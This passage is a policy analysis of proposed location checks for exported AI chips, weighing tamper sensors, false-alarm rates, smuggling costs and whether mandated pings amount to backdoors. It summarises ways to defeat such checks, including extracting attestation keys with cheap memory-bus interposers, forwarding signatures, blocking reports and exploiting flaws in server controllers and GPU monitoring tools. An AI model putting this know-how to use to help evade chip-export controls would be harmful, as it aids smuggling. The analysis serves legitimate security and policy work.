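Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, which would make false alarms expensive. Suppose each enclosure held one server with eight chips, and vibration, heat or a failing battery falsely triggered one enclosure in 1,000 each year. Across 125,000 servers, that would destroy 1,000 chips a year, worth $37.5 million at $37,500 each. False alarms would be far cheaper if the enclosure erased the chips' keys instead.

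Designers could instead seal a small security processor beside the GPU. This processor is much easier to protect, but an attacker could target its connection to the GPU.

Tamper-evident seals are a cheaper compromise. Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices, and the same approach could work for servers. If an owner had opened a tenth of the servers at a large site, an inspector who checked 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. This requires seals that are hard to copy and an inspector who is free to choose which servers to check. Ansari argues that this kind of assurance is the right standard for AI hardware and compares it to nuclear inspections, which are meant to expose cheating without making it physically impossible. But a seal can't report tampering remotely, so a chip in an opened server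 can keep answering its pings until the inspector arrives.

### A tampered chip can fall silent

A chip could send a warning when a sensor trips, but an owner who expects this will disconnect the chip from the network first. A more reliable method is to require regular signed replies and treat a missing reply as the warning. The tamper sensor then only has to erase the signing key, which makes the chip fail its next check.

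The drawback is that chips also miss checks when nobody has tampered with them, and the landmark server can't easily distinguish an erased key from a failed power supply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 IAPS study, separates blocking a location report from falsifying one. Falsifying one takes skill, but anyone can block a report by unplugging the machine.

A regulator could require owners to keep failed chips until an inspector or the manufacturer collected them. A company that reported 500 dead chips would then have to produce all 500. This would not reveal tampering on the day it happened, but owners would find it harder to explain why a chip had stopped reporting.

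### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a regulator checks one million chips every day, and 0.1% of untampered chips fail each check. That produces 1,000 false alarms a day. BIS could not investigate them all with the ten or so extra staff that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to require.

If failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, a second check removes almost all false alarms. An untampered chip has a 0.1% chance of failing each check, so its chance of failing both is one in a million.

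Grouping the results by site also helps. If the chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, each site averages one false failure a day, and ten or more at the same site in a day would be very unusual.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms if failures are independent |
|---|---|
| One failed check | 1,000 a day |
| Two failed checks in a row | 1 a day |
| Three failed checks in a row | 1 in 1,000 days |
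| Ten or more failures at one site on the same day | 1 in about 25 years |

An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 620 a day. Even if all those chips were among the million under test, false alarms would outnumber real ones on the first check, but after a second check there would be hundreds of real alarms for every false one.

The site rule works best against large thefts. Removing 100 chips from a site would cause an obvious jump in failures. Removing five might bring the site's failures that day to six, which about one site in 1,700 reaches by chance. Repeated checks would still expose the theft, because the same five chips would fail every day.

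Real failures are often not independent, because a dead chip fails every check until someone replaces it. If 100 of the 1,000 failing chips had lasting faults, repeated checks would clear nearly all of the other 900 but leave those 100 on the list. If the regulator allowed two weeks for repairs, a smuggler would also have two weeks to move the chips.

A power cut or a faulty update could also silence all 1,000 chips at a site at once, just as a theft of all of them would. If every false failure came from such an outage, the 1,000 failures a day would amount to one silent site a day. That would be easier to deal with than 1,000 scattered failures, because one phone call could cover the whole site. But neither a second check an hour later nor the site rule would distinguish an outage from a theft. A few chips that stayed silent for days while others in the same building kept answering would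 be more useful evidence.

The 0.1% rate may be optimistic for location checks. IAPS thought, based on limited experiments with real ping times, that the strict speed-of-light limit might fail to confirm a truthfully reported location in more than half of cases. Many of those failures would recur at every check because they come from network routes that are consistently slow.

### What researchers have extracted from processors

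Confidential computing depends on attestation keys inside the processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, made public in October 2025, that recovers these keys by observing the encrypted data passing between a server's central processor and its memory. The researchers recovered keys from Intel processors that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign false statements that appeared to come from a protected machine. They also recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor.

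The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this type of attack. The weakness comes from memory encryption that always turns the same data into the same coded text. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces three physical attacks to this encryption method. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption in current processors.

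The attack also affected Nvidia's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection, and presented an attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. They do not report extracting a device key from an Nvidia GPU. The GPU's attestation could be genuine even when the central processor's attestation of the surrounding machine was false.

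This distinction matters for location checks because a borrowed signature has to travel. If a computer in Singapore borrowed one from a GPU in Shenzhen, a timed reply would reveal the delay. A system would be more vulnerable if it trusted the central processor to do the timing or to vouch for the GPU's presence. FAI recommends running pings inside existing confidential computing environments, so the attack is relevant to the design supporters favour.

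The memory attack would be hard to repeat on a GPU such as the H100, whose main memory is inside the chip package. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, where it is "very small and difficult to remove". Tee and Happel think an attacker could still extract the key with laboratory tools such as laser scanning microscopes or focused ion beams, which can alter microscopic circuits. They do not estimate the cost.

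The processor makers do not promise to stop these attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were outside the product's scope. Intel (2025) took the same position. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, write that Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks either. This limit is reasonable for a product that protects data in a well-guarded building, but in export enforcement the person guarding the building may be the attacker.

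A related attack needs only physical access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff have, and leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven (2025), a Belgian university whose researchers helped discover it. After TEE.fail, some services began to check that a processor was in a secure cloud site, or to accept only processors from an approved list. These defences depend on first establishing where the hardware is, so an export regulator cannot rely on them to prove its location.

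Outsiders also have trouble judging how well Nvidia's own system would withstand attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a more recent security study of Nvidia's GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

### What one stolen key permits

A computer in Singapore with a copy of a Shenzhen chip's key could pass both the signature check and the timing check. The landmark could not detect the copied key unless the real chip also answered or the computer replied when the chip was supposed to be off.

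Giving each chip its own key limits the damage from a stolen key. If every H100 shared one key, a thief who stole it could impersonate all of them. With separate keys, a smuggler who wants to hide 8,000 chips has to extract 8,000 keys. Each extraction also has to leave the chip working, because the key to a destroyed chip is useless to a smuggler.

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, warns that giving each chip its own key is not always enough. Each Intel processor of the type it discusses has its own attestation key, but a verifier cannot tell when a statement was signed with a stolen key. If an online service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker with one stolen key could impersonate as many machines as the service allows. A chip register is stricter because each chip on its list is supposed to reply.

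Separate keys would also fail to limit the damage if an attacker could obtain many at once. A firmware flaw that revealed keys without physical work, or a breach at the factory that installs them, would reduce the cost of attacking each chip to almost nothing. Once the verifier learned of a theft, it could reject the affected keys, but honest owners of those chips would then need another way to prove their location.

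### Recognising the chip without a stored key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip from tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Some devices use one to recreate a secret key each time they start, so they don't need to store the key permanently. Tee and Happel propose using the differences directly as a fingerprint.

Before sale, the verifier would run a program on each chip with many random starting numbers and record the results. The program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. After sale, the verifier would send the chip one of the recorded starting numbers, using each for only one check, and compare the new result with the recorded one.

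Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 H200s. It identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time with one run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs. At one million checks a day, the 1.2% error rate for single runs would produce 12,000 errors a day. With so few chips tested, the true accuracy of the two-run method could be as low as 98.5%, which would produce 15,000 errors a day. The researchers still have to test whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move and change temperature.

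The program's running time is a bigger problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 ms. Under the strict limit, that is enough to hide up to 4,350 km of extra distance, well over the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Removing the time limit would not help, because a computer in Singapore could forward the challenge to the real chip elsewhere and wait for its answer. To replace the device key, the method would need a much faster program or one that an owner cannot speed up.

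### The July 2025 critique of AI chip security

Baker and colleagues' working paper from July 2025 concludes that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". They drew on 18 interviews and earlier research, and identified six problems:

- *Track record.* Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related hardware.
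- *Security practices.* Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia's GPUs use a broader-purpose processor where experts would prefer a part of the chip that handled only security.
- *Competing priorities.* Stronger security can reduce speed or delay a product's release.
- *Supply chains.* A government may not trust the company that designed or made the chip.
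- *Physical control.* The chip may spend its life in the hands of an adversary.
- *Permanence.* Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have unfixable flaws that let owners bypass the mechanisms. But they acknowledge that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough.

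The critique concerns agreements between rival states, which are a harder problem than US export enforcement. The United States has less reason than China would to distrust a chip that Nvidia designed, so the supply-chain problem is smaller. The physical-control problem is just as serious, because a smuggler can keep the chip for as long as tampering takes. The critique also applies more strongly to complex mechanisms. To answer a ping, a chip has to protect a key and sign a number, but to monitor work it also has to protect the software or circuits that interpret that work.

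Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices as one option. Engineers could design them for security without slowing the AI chip, and replace a faulty device without replacing the GPU. The devices would still need safeguards to stop the owner from disconnecting or bypassing them.

### Does cheating cost enough to deter smugglers?

FAI accepts that pings in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need significant research. It argues that the pings would still deter smuggling, particularly for large data centres, because the operator would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips. On this view, the check can be breakable as long as it makes each chip too expensive to hide.

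AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, that were smuggled to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months, or about $37,500 per chip. The Center for AI Safety puts the value of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5–7 billion, or $36,000–50,000 each. A smuggler's profit is smaller because he has to buy the chips first.

Nobody has published a reliable cost for extracting a GPU's device key, but a rough calculation shows how high it would have to be to deter smugglers. If a smuggler could reuse the equipment and each chip took a technician one day at $500 a day, hiding 8,000 chips would cost $4 million in wages, only 1.3% of the shipment's value. At $5,000 per chip, the total would be $40 million, or 13%, which might remove much of the profit. At $20,000 per chip, it would be $160 million, more than half the value of the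 chips, which would deter most smugglers.

FAI's argument therefore holds if extraction needs expensive laboratory work on every chip, but not if a cheap method works repeatedly, as it did on the Intel processors. The number of people involved might matter more than their wages. If each technician handled one chip a day and worked 250 days a year, 8,000 chips would take 32 technicians a year, and any of them could inform the authorities. FAI also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected.

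How a smuggler would evade reporting also depends on the type of smuggler. IAPS distinguishes companies that have little to gain from cheating, those that will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, and those that do not care if they are discovered. An established cloud company that wanted to keep buying chips would have to falsify its replies. A shell company set up for a single deal could let its chips stop replying, without any technical work, and close before an inspector arrived.

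Checks could still limit how many chips a shell company diverted. In the Russian case, 8,000 chips in six months is about 44 a day. Suppose each chip had to respond to a check within 30 days of sale, and BIS took another 30 days to investigate the first missing responses and stop further sales. About 2,600 chips would have been diverted instead of 8,000. If the investigation had taken five months, the check would not have prevented any of the diversion.

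## What new openings would these functions give an attacker?

Besides owners who want to hide a chip, a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or a competitor might attack its checks to harm an owner who has followed every rule. According to O'Grady's essay for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, someone who found a flaw in the security mechanism could learn where governments, armed forces and infrastructure companies keep their chips, or could break in through the mechanism to disrupt or disable them.

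An attacker would find location data on servers outside the data centre, but to disable a chip, they would need a way to send commands to it or to the server containing it.

### What a break-in would yield

| Part | What an attacker could gain | Would the Act add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Forged replies in one chip's name | No, but it would give the key a new use |
| Chip firmware | Control of the chip and access to the customer's work | Only the extra code |
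| Reporting software on the server | False or missing reports, and control of the server if the software has administrator rights | Yes, for owners who do not already run such software |
| Management controller | Control of the server, including its power supply | No, and pings do not need it |
| Update channel | Control of every chip that installs a malicious update | No, but owners might have to install more updates, sooner |
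| Landmark servers | False timings, and the internet addresses of nearby chips | Yes |
| Central record | A list of chips, sites and users | Partly, because BIS already holds licence applications |

An outsider with a copied device key could answer pings while posing as the chip. The outsider could not use the key to read the customer's work or command the chip. But the verifier might see two machines responding as the same chip. Smuggling with a copied key looks the same, so the owner would have to show that the real chip had never moved. Copying a key generally takes physical work on the machine, so few outsiders would choose this attack.

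Blocking reports is easier than forging them. An attacker could flood a landmark server or a site's internet connection with traffic, causing chips that had not been diverted to miss their checks. If BIS treated every missed check as possible diversion, an attacker could easily send inspectors to a competitor's data centre. A thief could use the same method to delay discovery of stolen chips.

Firmware is a valuable target for an attacker because it controls the chip while the chip handles the customer's models and data. A signing function adds little code, since it only accepts a random number of fixed length and returns a signature. Code that classified workloads or checked licences would be longer and accept more kinds of input, and each kind is another chance for a programming mistake.

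The update channel would give an attacker the widest control, because anyone who can sign firmware updates can change every chip that installs them. Nvidia already has this power, but owners can test an update on a few machines first or skip it. A rule requiring owners to install updates by a short deadline would weaken that protection, so a faulty or malicious update would reach more machines before anyone noticed.

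A break-in at one landmark server would affect only the chips that report to it. The attacker could record arrival times later than the real ones to make those chips seem too far away, or collect the addresses of the machines that hold them. If owners had opened their firewalls to the landmark, the attacker would also have a permitted route to those machines.

### Could an adversary find sensitive data centres?

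Pings alone would give an attacker only a rough location for each chip. The Center for AI Safety puts their accuracy at about 50 miles, which is often no better than looking up a machine's internet address. A list of street addresses, chip numbers and customers' names would be much more useful, and both drafts of the Act let the Secretary of Commerce keep one for chips abroad. The list would add little about the location of large data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites, but it could show who uses them, how many chips each customer has, and where the small, unannounced sites are.

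This danger would remain if in-person inspections replaced pings. The new code would be gone, but auditors would still need a database of the chips' addresses and the inspection results. BIS already has the addresses on licence applications, so the database would mostly add information about what happened later, such as moves, changes of user and failed checks.

The Center for AI Safety replies that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Companies could run pings that way, but the Secretary could still demand information for the central record. CSET recommends concentrating the data further, in a single body that would know where every chip should be. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A dishonest reseller could then no longer break the chain of reports, but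 one break-in could expose the records for every chip. CSET makes a good case for a single body, but that body's security would matter as much as the accuracy of its pings.

Central services of this kind have flaws. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) records one in a licensing service that Nvidia provides for its software. The service did not check identities properly, so it could disclose information to an attacker. Nvidia released a fixed version in February 2026.

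O'Grady's warning about American government systems is weaker than his warning about allies. He argues that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in the mechanism would expose both. But the June amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, so their owners would not have to report and could leave reporting software off their machines. Allied governments that import chips would not have this exemption. American systems could still be exposed if manufacturers built the function into the firmware of every chip, because an attacker who could reach the code might exploit it even if nobody had ever used it.

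Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist writing in Tech Policy Press, similarly fears that beacons, GPS components or "call home" features would create a global digital footprint that broadcasts sensitive locations. A beacon that anyone could receive would do that, but a ping system can avoid it if the machine replies only to genuine landmarks. The landmark would sign its request, and the machine would check the signature before the timed exchange began, so the check would add nothing to the measured delay. Without this precaution, anyone who knew a machine's address could ping its chip from several places and work out roughly where it was.

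Someone watching the network could still see messages passing between a building and known landmark servers, and guess that the building contained AI chips. Sending the messages through a relay would disguise them but delay them. An extra 10 ms on the round trip adds 1,500 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark, which would often make the location check useless.

### Could an adversary disable the chips?

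A function that only reports has no command for stopping a chip. An attacker who took over every landmark could falsify or delete the results, but the chips would keep working. To stop them, the attacker would need another flaw that let someone with access to the reporting code take control of the server or the chip.

If a function can act on the chip, an attacker can use it to do what it was designed to do. O'Grady gives two examples from a January 2024 RAND proposal. Offline licensing makes a chip depend on renewed licences, as Petrie's design does, and fixed sets let a chip communicate only with a limited number or type of other chips. O'Grady fears that attackers could use such controls to make American chips useless, which could endanger lives if a hospital or other critical service had no backup.

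If chips needed licences to keep running, an attacker could stop them by blocking the renewal service, without breaking into any chip. Suppose 100,000 chips each need a new licence every seven days, and the renewals are spread evenly over the week. If chips renewed only at the last moment and the service failed, about 14,000 would stop each day, and all would stop within a week. If each chip renewed three days early, the operator would have three days to restore the service before any chip stopped. In a ping system, the same outage would cause 100,000 missed reports but wouldn't stop any chips.

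A tamper sensor that erases keys does more than report tampering, but it would not normally stop the chip from working. An attacker who could trigger it falsely would make untampered chips fail their checks.

O'Grady's fear that reporting could lead to remote control has some basis in what supporters have written. The IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, says that regulators might remotely lock or throttle noncompliant chips once suitable on-chip mechanisms exist, and the June amendment does not plainly forbid that. This is a good reason to oppose adding control functions, but a weak reason to oppose a ping, which has no control functions.

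The Center for AI Safety goes further and says that ping software could not alter a chip's performance or disable it. That is true of the design, but whether it would stay true after a break-in depends on how well engineers had separated the reporting code from everything else. Existing products have a mixed record on this.

### Flaws in parts that already do similar work

Management controllers are built to act on a server as well as report on it. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware from the company AMI that many servers use. The flaw let an attacker on the network bypass the login check. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the attacker could then control the server, alter its firmware, make it reboot endlessly or permanently damage it with excessive voltage. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates the flaw 10.0, the highest possible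 score on CVSS, the industry's severity scale.

AMI issued patches the same month. By then, researchers had found more than 1,000 servers with MegaRAC controllers exposed to the internet, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. On 25 June, 106 days after the disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a 16 July deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but CISA's listing is independent evidence of real attacks.

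A GPU server can have another controller that manages the GPUs. GBHackers (2025) reported a flaw in the one on Nvidia's Hopper boards, with a severity of 8.1. An attacker who already had administrator rights on the server's main controller could gain the same rights on the GPU controller, then run code on the GPUs or permanently disable them. Nvidia released a patch on 28 February 2025. On a server with both this flaw and the MegaRAC flaw, an outsider could have reached the GPUs over the network without a password.

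An attacker might also get in by renting chips as a customer. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, which share one operating system but are meant to be isolated from each other. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw that let a malicious container take full control of the machine. The flaw was in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which many AI services use. On shared machines, the attacker could then reach other customers' data and models, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025). The attacker could also have falsified the readings of any monitoring software there. Çıtak (2025), in *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes*, reports Wiz's estimate that about 37% of cloud environments were susceptible. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* recorded no known exploitation as of 18 July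 2025.

Monitoring tools are the closest comparison for new reporting software. AMD's Device Metrics Exporter was intended to publish readings from AMD's AI chips, but it also left a control interface open to the network. AMD confirmed that a remote attacker could change a GPU's configuration without logging in, which could slow the chip or make it unavailable, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-0481*. AMD says that the flaw affected the tool only when installed from a package for Debian-based operating systems, and that data-centre firewalls greatly reduce the practical risk. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) records no known exploitation but says an attacker could automate the attack.

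A flaw in Nvidia's equivalent, DCGM Exporter, shows that even a tool that only reports can be attacked. An attacker could overload it without logging in. This would stop GPU monitoring and alerts, and a long attack could destabilise the whole machine, according to CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*. CERT.UG rates the flaw as medium, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.2 and adds that it might disclose information. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the fix to 28 July, the day INCIBE published its entry. In a compulsory reporting system, a similar attack would stop an honest owner's chips from reporting.

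| Part | Severity | Extent | Repair | Known attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC | 10.0 | Over 1,000 servers exposed online | Same month as disclosure | Yes, by June 2025 | Censys, Daily Security Review, CISA |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | 9.0 | About 37% of cloud environments | Versions after 1.17.7 | None recorded, July 2025 | Çıtak, MITRE |
| AMD Device Metrics Exporter | 9.2 | Nine chip models, Debian package only | Fixed versions listed with the notice | None recorded, May 2026 | AMD, GCVE, vuln.today |
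| Nvidia DCGM Exporter | 8.2 | Not given | Same day as the notice | Not given | INCIBE, AhnLab |

The scores come from different versions of the severity scale, so small differences between them mean little. The figures for extent are not comparable either, because an attacker could reach the 1,000 servers over the internet, while an attack on the 37% would start with someone running a malicious container inside the cloud.

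The makers repaired these flaws quickly. The attacks on MegaRAC became public more than three months after AMI released patches, so the lasting danger came from owners who had not installed them. An operator may hesitate to take a server out of service for a patch during a long training run. Any reporting function would need similar repairs for as long as it remained compulsory.

Stack.watch, a site that follows the US vulnerability database, does not include Fleet Intelligence in its list of Nvidia products with recorded flaws or among the individual flaws it shows for 13 October to 17 November 2026. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because it became generally available only in May. It also builds on other programs, including Nvidia's DCGM, and could inherit their flaws. The July flaw was in DCGM Exporter, a separate program, so it does not show that Fleet Intelligence was vulnerable.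 The site also lists a flaw in NVSentinel, another Nvidia health-monitoring tool, which accepted health reports from programs on the same machine without checking who had sent them.

Stack.watch counted 418 flaws across all Nvidia products by mid-November 2026, up from 174 in the whole of 2025. The rise may be due as much to people searching harder as to worse code, and many of the recent entries concern software for building AI models. Most flaws never lead to a known attack. For example, when heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* described a batch of flaws in Nvidia's server and network products, patches were available and nobody had reported attacks. Still, with so many flaws found in existing products, any new reporting program is very unlikely to be free of them.

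### How much of the risk is already there?

The Center for AI Safety argues that pings would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities" because they would extend attestation features that AI chips already have. A software check would indeed add no hardware flaws, but it could add flaws in software or firmware, as all those described above were. A stronger argument is that pings would add relatively little to what an attacker can already target. A typical GPU server has a management controller, drivers, container tools and monitoring software, and pings would add some code, a connection and a database.

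The comparison is persuasive for a cloud company that already uses Fleet Intelligence. Its machines already contact Nvidia regularly, so a ping would add only a few short messages and the code to sign one number on time. An attacker who could exploit that code would probably find an easier target on the same server. Nvidia plans to make non-US neoclouds use the service, so many of the companies the Act targets will have monitoring software and a connection to Nvidia whether or not Congress passes the Act.

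The comparison doesn't hold for owners who have none of this. An air-gapped data centre has no internet connection for an attacker to use, and opening one for pings would be a much bigger change than adding the few lines of code that answer them. Some owners of connected machines have also chosen not to send data to an outside service, perhaps because their security staff judged the risk too high. Making an agent compulsory would override that choice, and might affect careful owners most. Older chips such as the H100, which Fleet Intelligence cannot attest, would also need more new code.

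A mandate could also make owners' systems more alike. Owners now use different monitoring tools, or none, so a flaw in one tool leaves many sites unaffected. If a million chips sat in 125,000 servers that all ran the same reporting program, a single flaw could affect every server until its owner patched it. A rule that specified what a report must contain but let several companies write the software would limit the damage, but the verifier would then have to test several programs.

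### Design choices that limit the harm, and their costs

If a server behind a firewall opens the connection to the landmark, the firewall can keep rejecting every unsolicited message. The landmark can still time the server's reply by sending its random number over that connection. However, the owner's machine then controls when the connection happens, so the verifier needs to set a fixed schedule and follow up on missed connections. An outgoing connection still carries some risk, because a compromised landmark could send back a malicious message.

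Collecting less data makes the central record less valuable to a thief. The June amendment concerns whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, so a landmark could report only a yes or no and delete the timings. A second body could hold the list that matches chip numbers to customers, and a thief would then need to break into both. These measures would slow investigations and leave fewer past records to search. Investigators could not, for example, look back for a sudden change in reply time that might show someone had moved a chip.

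A program that only needs to read data should not have permission to change anything. Nvidia says that its agent performs read-only operations and that the service cannot modify a GPU's configuration, but these statements describe only what the software is written to do. If an attacker took over the agent, the damage would depend on the rights the operating system had given it and on which of its interfaces were open to the network. The agent includes a small web server that supplies its readings to other programs (Nvidia, 2026). Owners who close such interfaces, or restrict them to their own machines, lose some convenience but avoid the kind of exposure that caused AMD's problem.

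Nvidia has released the agent's source code, so owners can check these claims. They can also verify what the agent collects by writing sample output to a local file, as Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence explains. Outsiders cannot inspect the cloud service or the chip's firmware in the same way. Publishing code also helps attackers look for mistakes, but keeping it secret gives limited protection. Eclypsium found that attackers could fairly easily study the MegaRAC firmware in the form AMI distributed.

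Using separate keys for separate jobs limits what an attacker can do with a stolen one. For example, a key that signs location replies should not also sign firmware updates or give administrators access. Each machine also needs its own keys, which is easy to get wrong. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24218* (2026) describes how Nvidia's factory process copied the same system image to many DGX servers, including the keys that identify each machine for remote login. An attacker could therefore make one server pass for another. Whoever installs the device keys inside GPUs, which are separate from these login keys, has to avoid the same mistake. Using more keys also means keeping and protecting more records.

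Servers should keep running customers' work when reporting fails, whether because the agent crashes, the landmark disappears or BIS loses its database. The drawback is that a smuggler's chips would keep running too. If a regulator insisted on a function that could restrict chips, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. One stolen password would then not be enough to stop a data centre, but legitimate enforcement would take longer.

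Honest owners also need to be able to switch off a reporting function that turns out to be dangerous. The Center for AI Safety says that owners would control the ping software, which would let them switch it off. But a dishonest owner could then stop reporting for weeks and blame a security flaw. A regulator could limit this by accepting a pause only when the software's maker has confirmed the flaw, and by sending an auditor if the pause continues after the patch.

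Outside testing finds flaws before attackers do, or at least soon after. Independent researchers discovered both the MegaRAC and the Container Toolkit flaws. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find weaknesses. The trade associations go further and want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety objects that nobody can meet this condition without deploying the technology first. A staged introduction would avoid this problem. Companies could start with a few thousand chips at willing sites, pay outsiders to attack the chips, the landmarks and the database, and expand once they had fixed the flaws found. This would take time, and diversion would continue meanwhile.

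Isolated sites could avoid new software if the Commerce Department accepted audits instead. An auditor could use the chips' keys without an internet connection by bringing fresh random numbers to the site and collecting the signed replies. Nvidia's agent has an offline mode that writes its readings to local files, but an owner could edit those files unless the chip had signed the readings. Inspections cost more per diverted chip found, and they also create a security risk because outsiders must bring equipment into some of the owner's most sensitive buildings.

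Old chips are the hardest to keep secure. O'Grady warns that if the rules change as technology advances, chips made under earlier rules could keep their flaws, and security teams already struggle with products that manufacturers no longer support. Regulators could require a chip to report only while its manufacturer still repairs the reporting software. Manufacturers would then have to test each patch on several generations of chips, which takes money and engineers' time. Once support ended, the owner could remove the software and switch to audits.

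## Is a mandated reporting function a backdoor, and what do earlier mandates show?

Nvidia and supporters of the Chip Security Act both say that AI chips should have no backdoors, but they disagree about the Act, partly because they use the word differently. In the usual technical sense, a backdoor is a built-in means of access or control that bypasses the owner's security. A kill switch is a backdoor if it works against the owner's wishes.

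### Beijing's accusation and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had let H20 sales resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed, in a statement quoted by TRT World, that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technologies for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely.

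The regulator did not name the experts or describe a flaw that anyone could check. A technology can be mature without being in the H20. Supporters of the Act also argue that existing chips could verify their location after a software update, but they present this as an advantage. The regulator told Nvidia to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a way to access or control them remotely.

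A week later Nvidia published a longer reply in English and Chinese, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches and built-in backdoors "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would create such a flaw. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

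These are sound arguments against kill switches, but the statement never mentions location checks. Nvidia also accepts some software that reports on a chip, including performance monitoring and bug reporting, if the user knows about it and consents. Several of Nvidia's examples, such as game consoles, would fall outside the June 2026 amendment, which covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

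The Center for AI Safety replies that the Act forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and that a ping is none of these. It quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". But the quotation leaves out the word "optional", which comes directly before "software features" in Nvidia's post. A ping that an owner must answer to comply with export rules is not optional, even if the owner can switch it off.

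### Is a ping a backdoor?

A signed ping gives the landmark server a signature and a travel time, but no access to the customer's files and no way to send the chip commands. If the exchange passes through the owner's firewall, the owner's security stays in place, so the ping is not a backdoor. The reporting function would be a backdoor if it ran on a management controller with its own network connection and the owner could neither inspect nor block it.

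The Center for AI Safety reaches the same conclusion partly by defining a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access. That definition is too narrow because it leaves out the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that let investigators decrypt calls. The US government announced Clipper publicly, and the Center itself calls it a backdoor. Publishing a function lets people examine it, but doesn't stop it from bypassing the owner's security.

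Telemetry sent to a government is harder to classify. If the chip only sends readings, compulsory telemetry is closer to surveillance than to a backdoor, because nobody can use the readings to control the chip. How intrusive it is depends on what the readings reveal. "Spyware" usually implies that the user has not agreed. A data-centre owner might accept the reporting as a condition of buying the chips, while the companies renting them have never heard of it, so the owner's consent doesn't cover everyone whose work the chips handle. The reporting program would be a backdoor if it also accepted remote commands that the owner could not refuse.

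Remote disabling meets the definition of a backdoor if someone can use it against the owner's wishes, even when a published law authorises it. A chip that stops when its licence expires is a less obvious case, because nobody has to send it a shutdown command. But whoever issues the licences can still stop the chip by withholding a renewal. The owner could block a shutdown command with a firewall, but a firewall wouldn't help here because the chip needs the renewal to keep running.

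### Could a location check become something more?

Many critics worry less about the reporting itself than about what might be added later. Once every exported chip had to run a reporting program, adding another function to it would be easier than persuading owners to install such a program in the first place.

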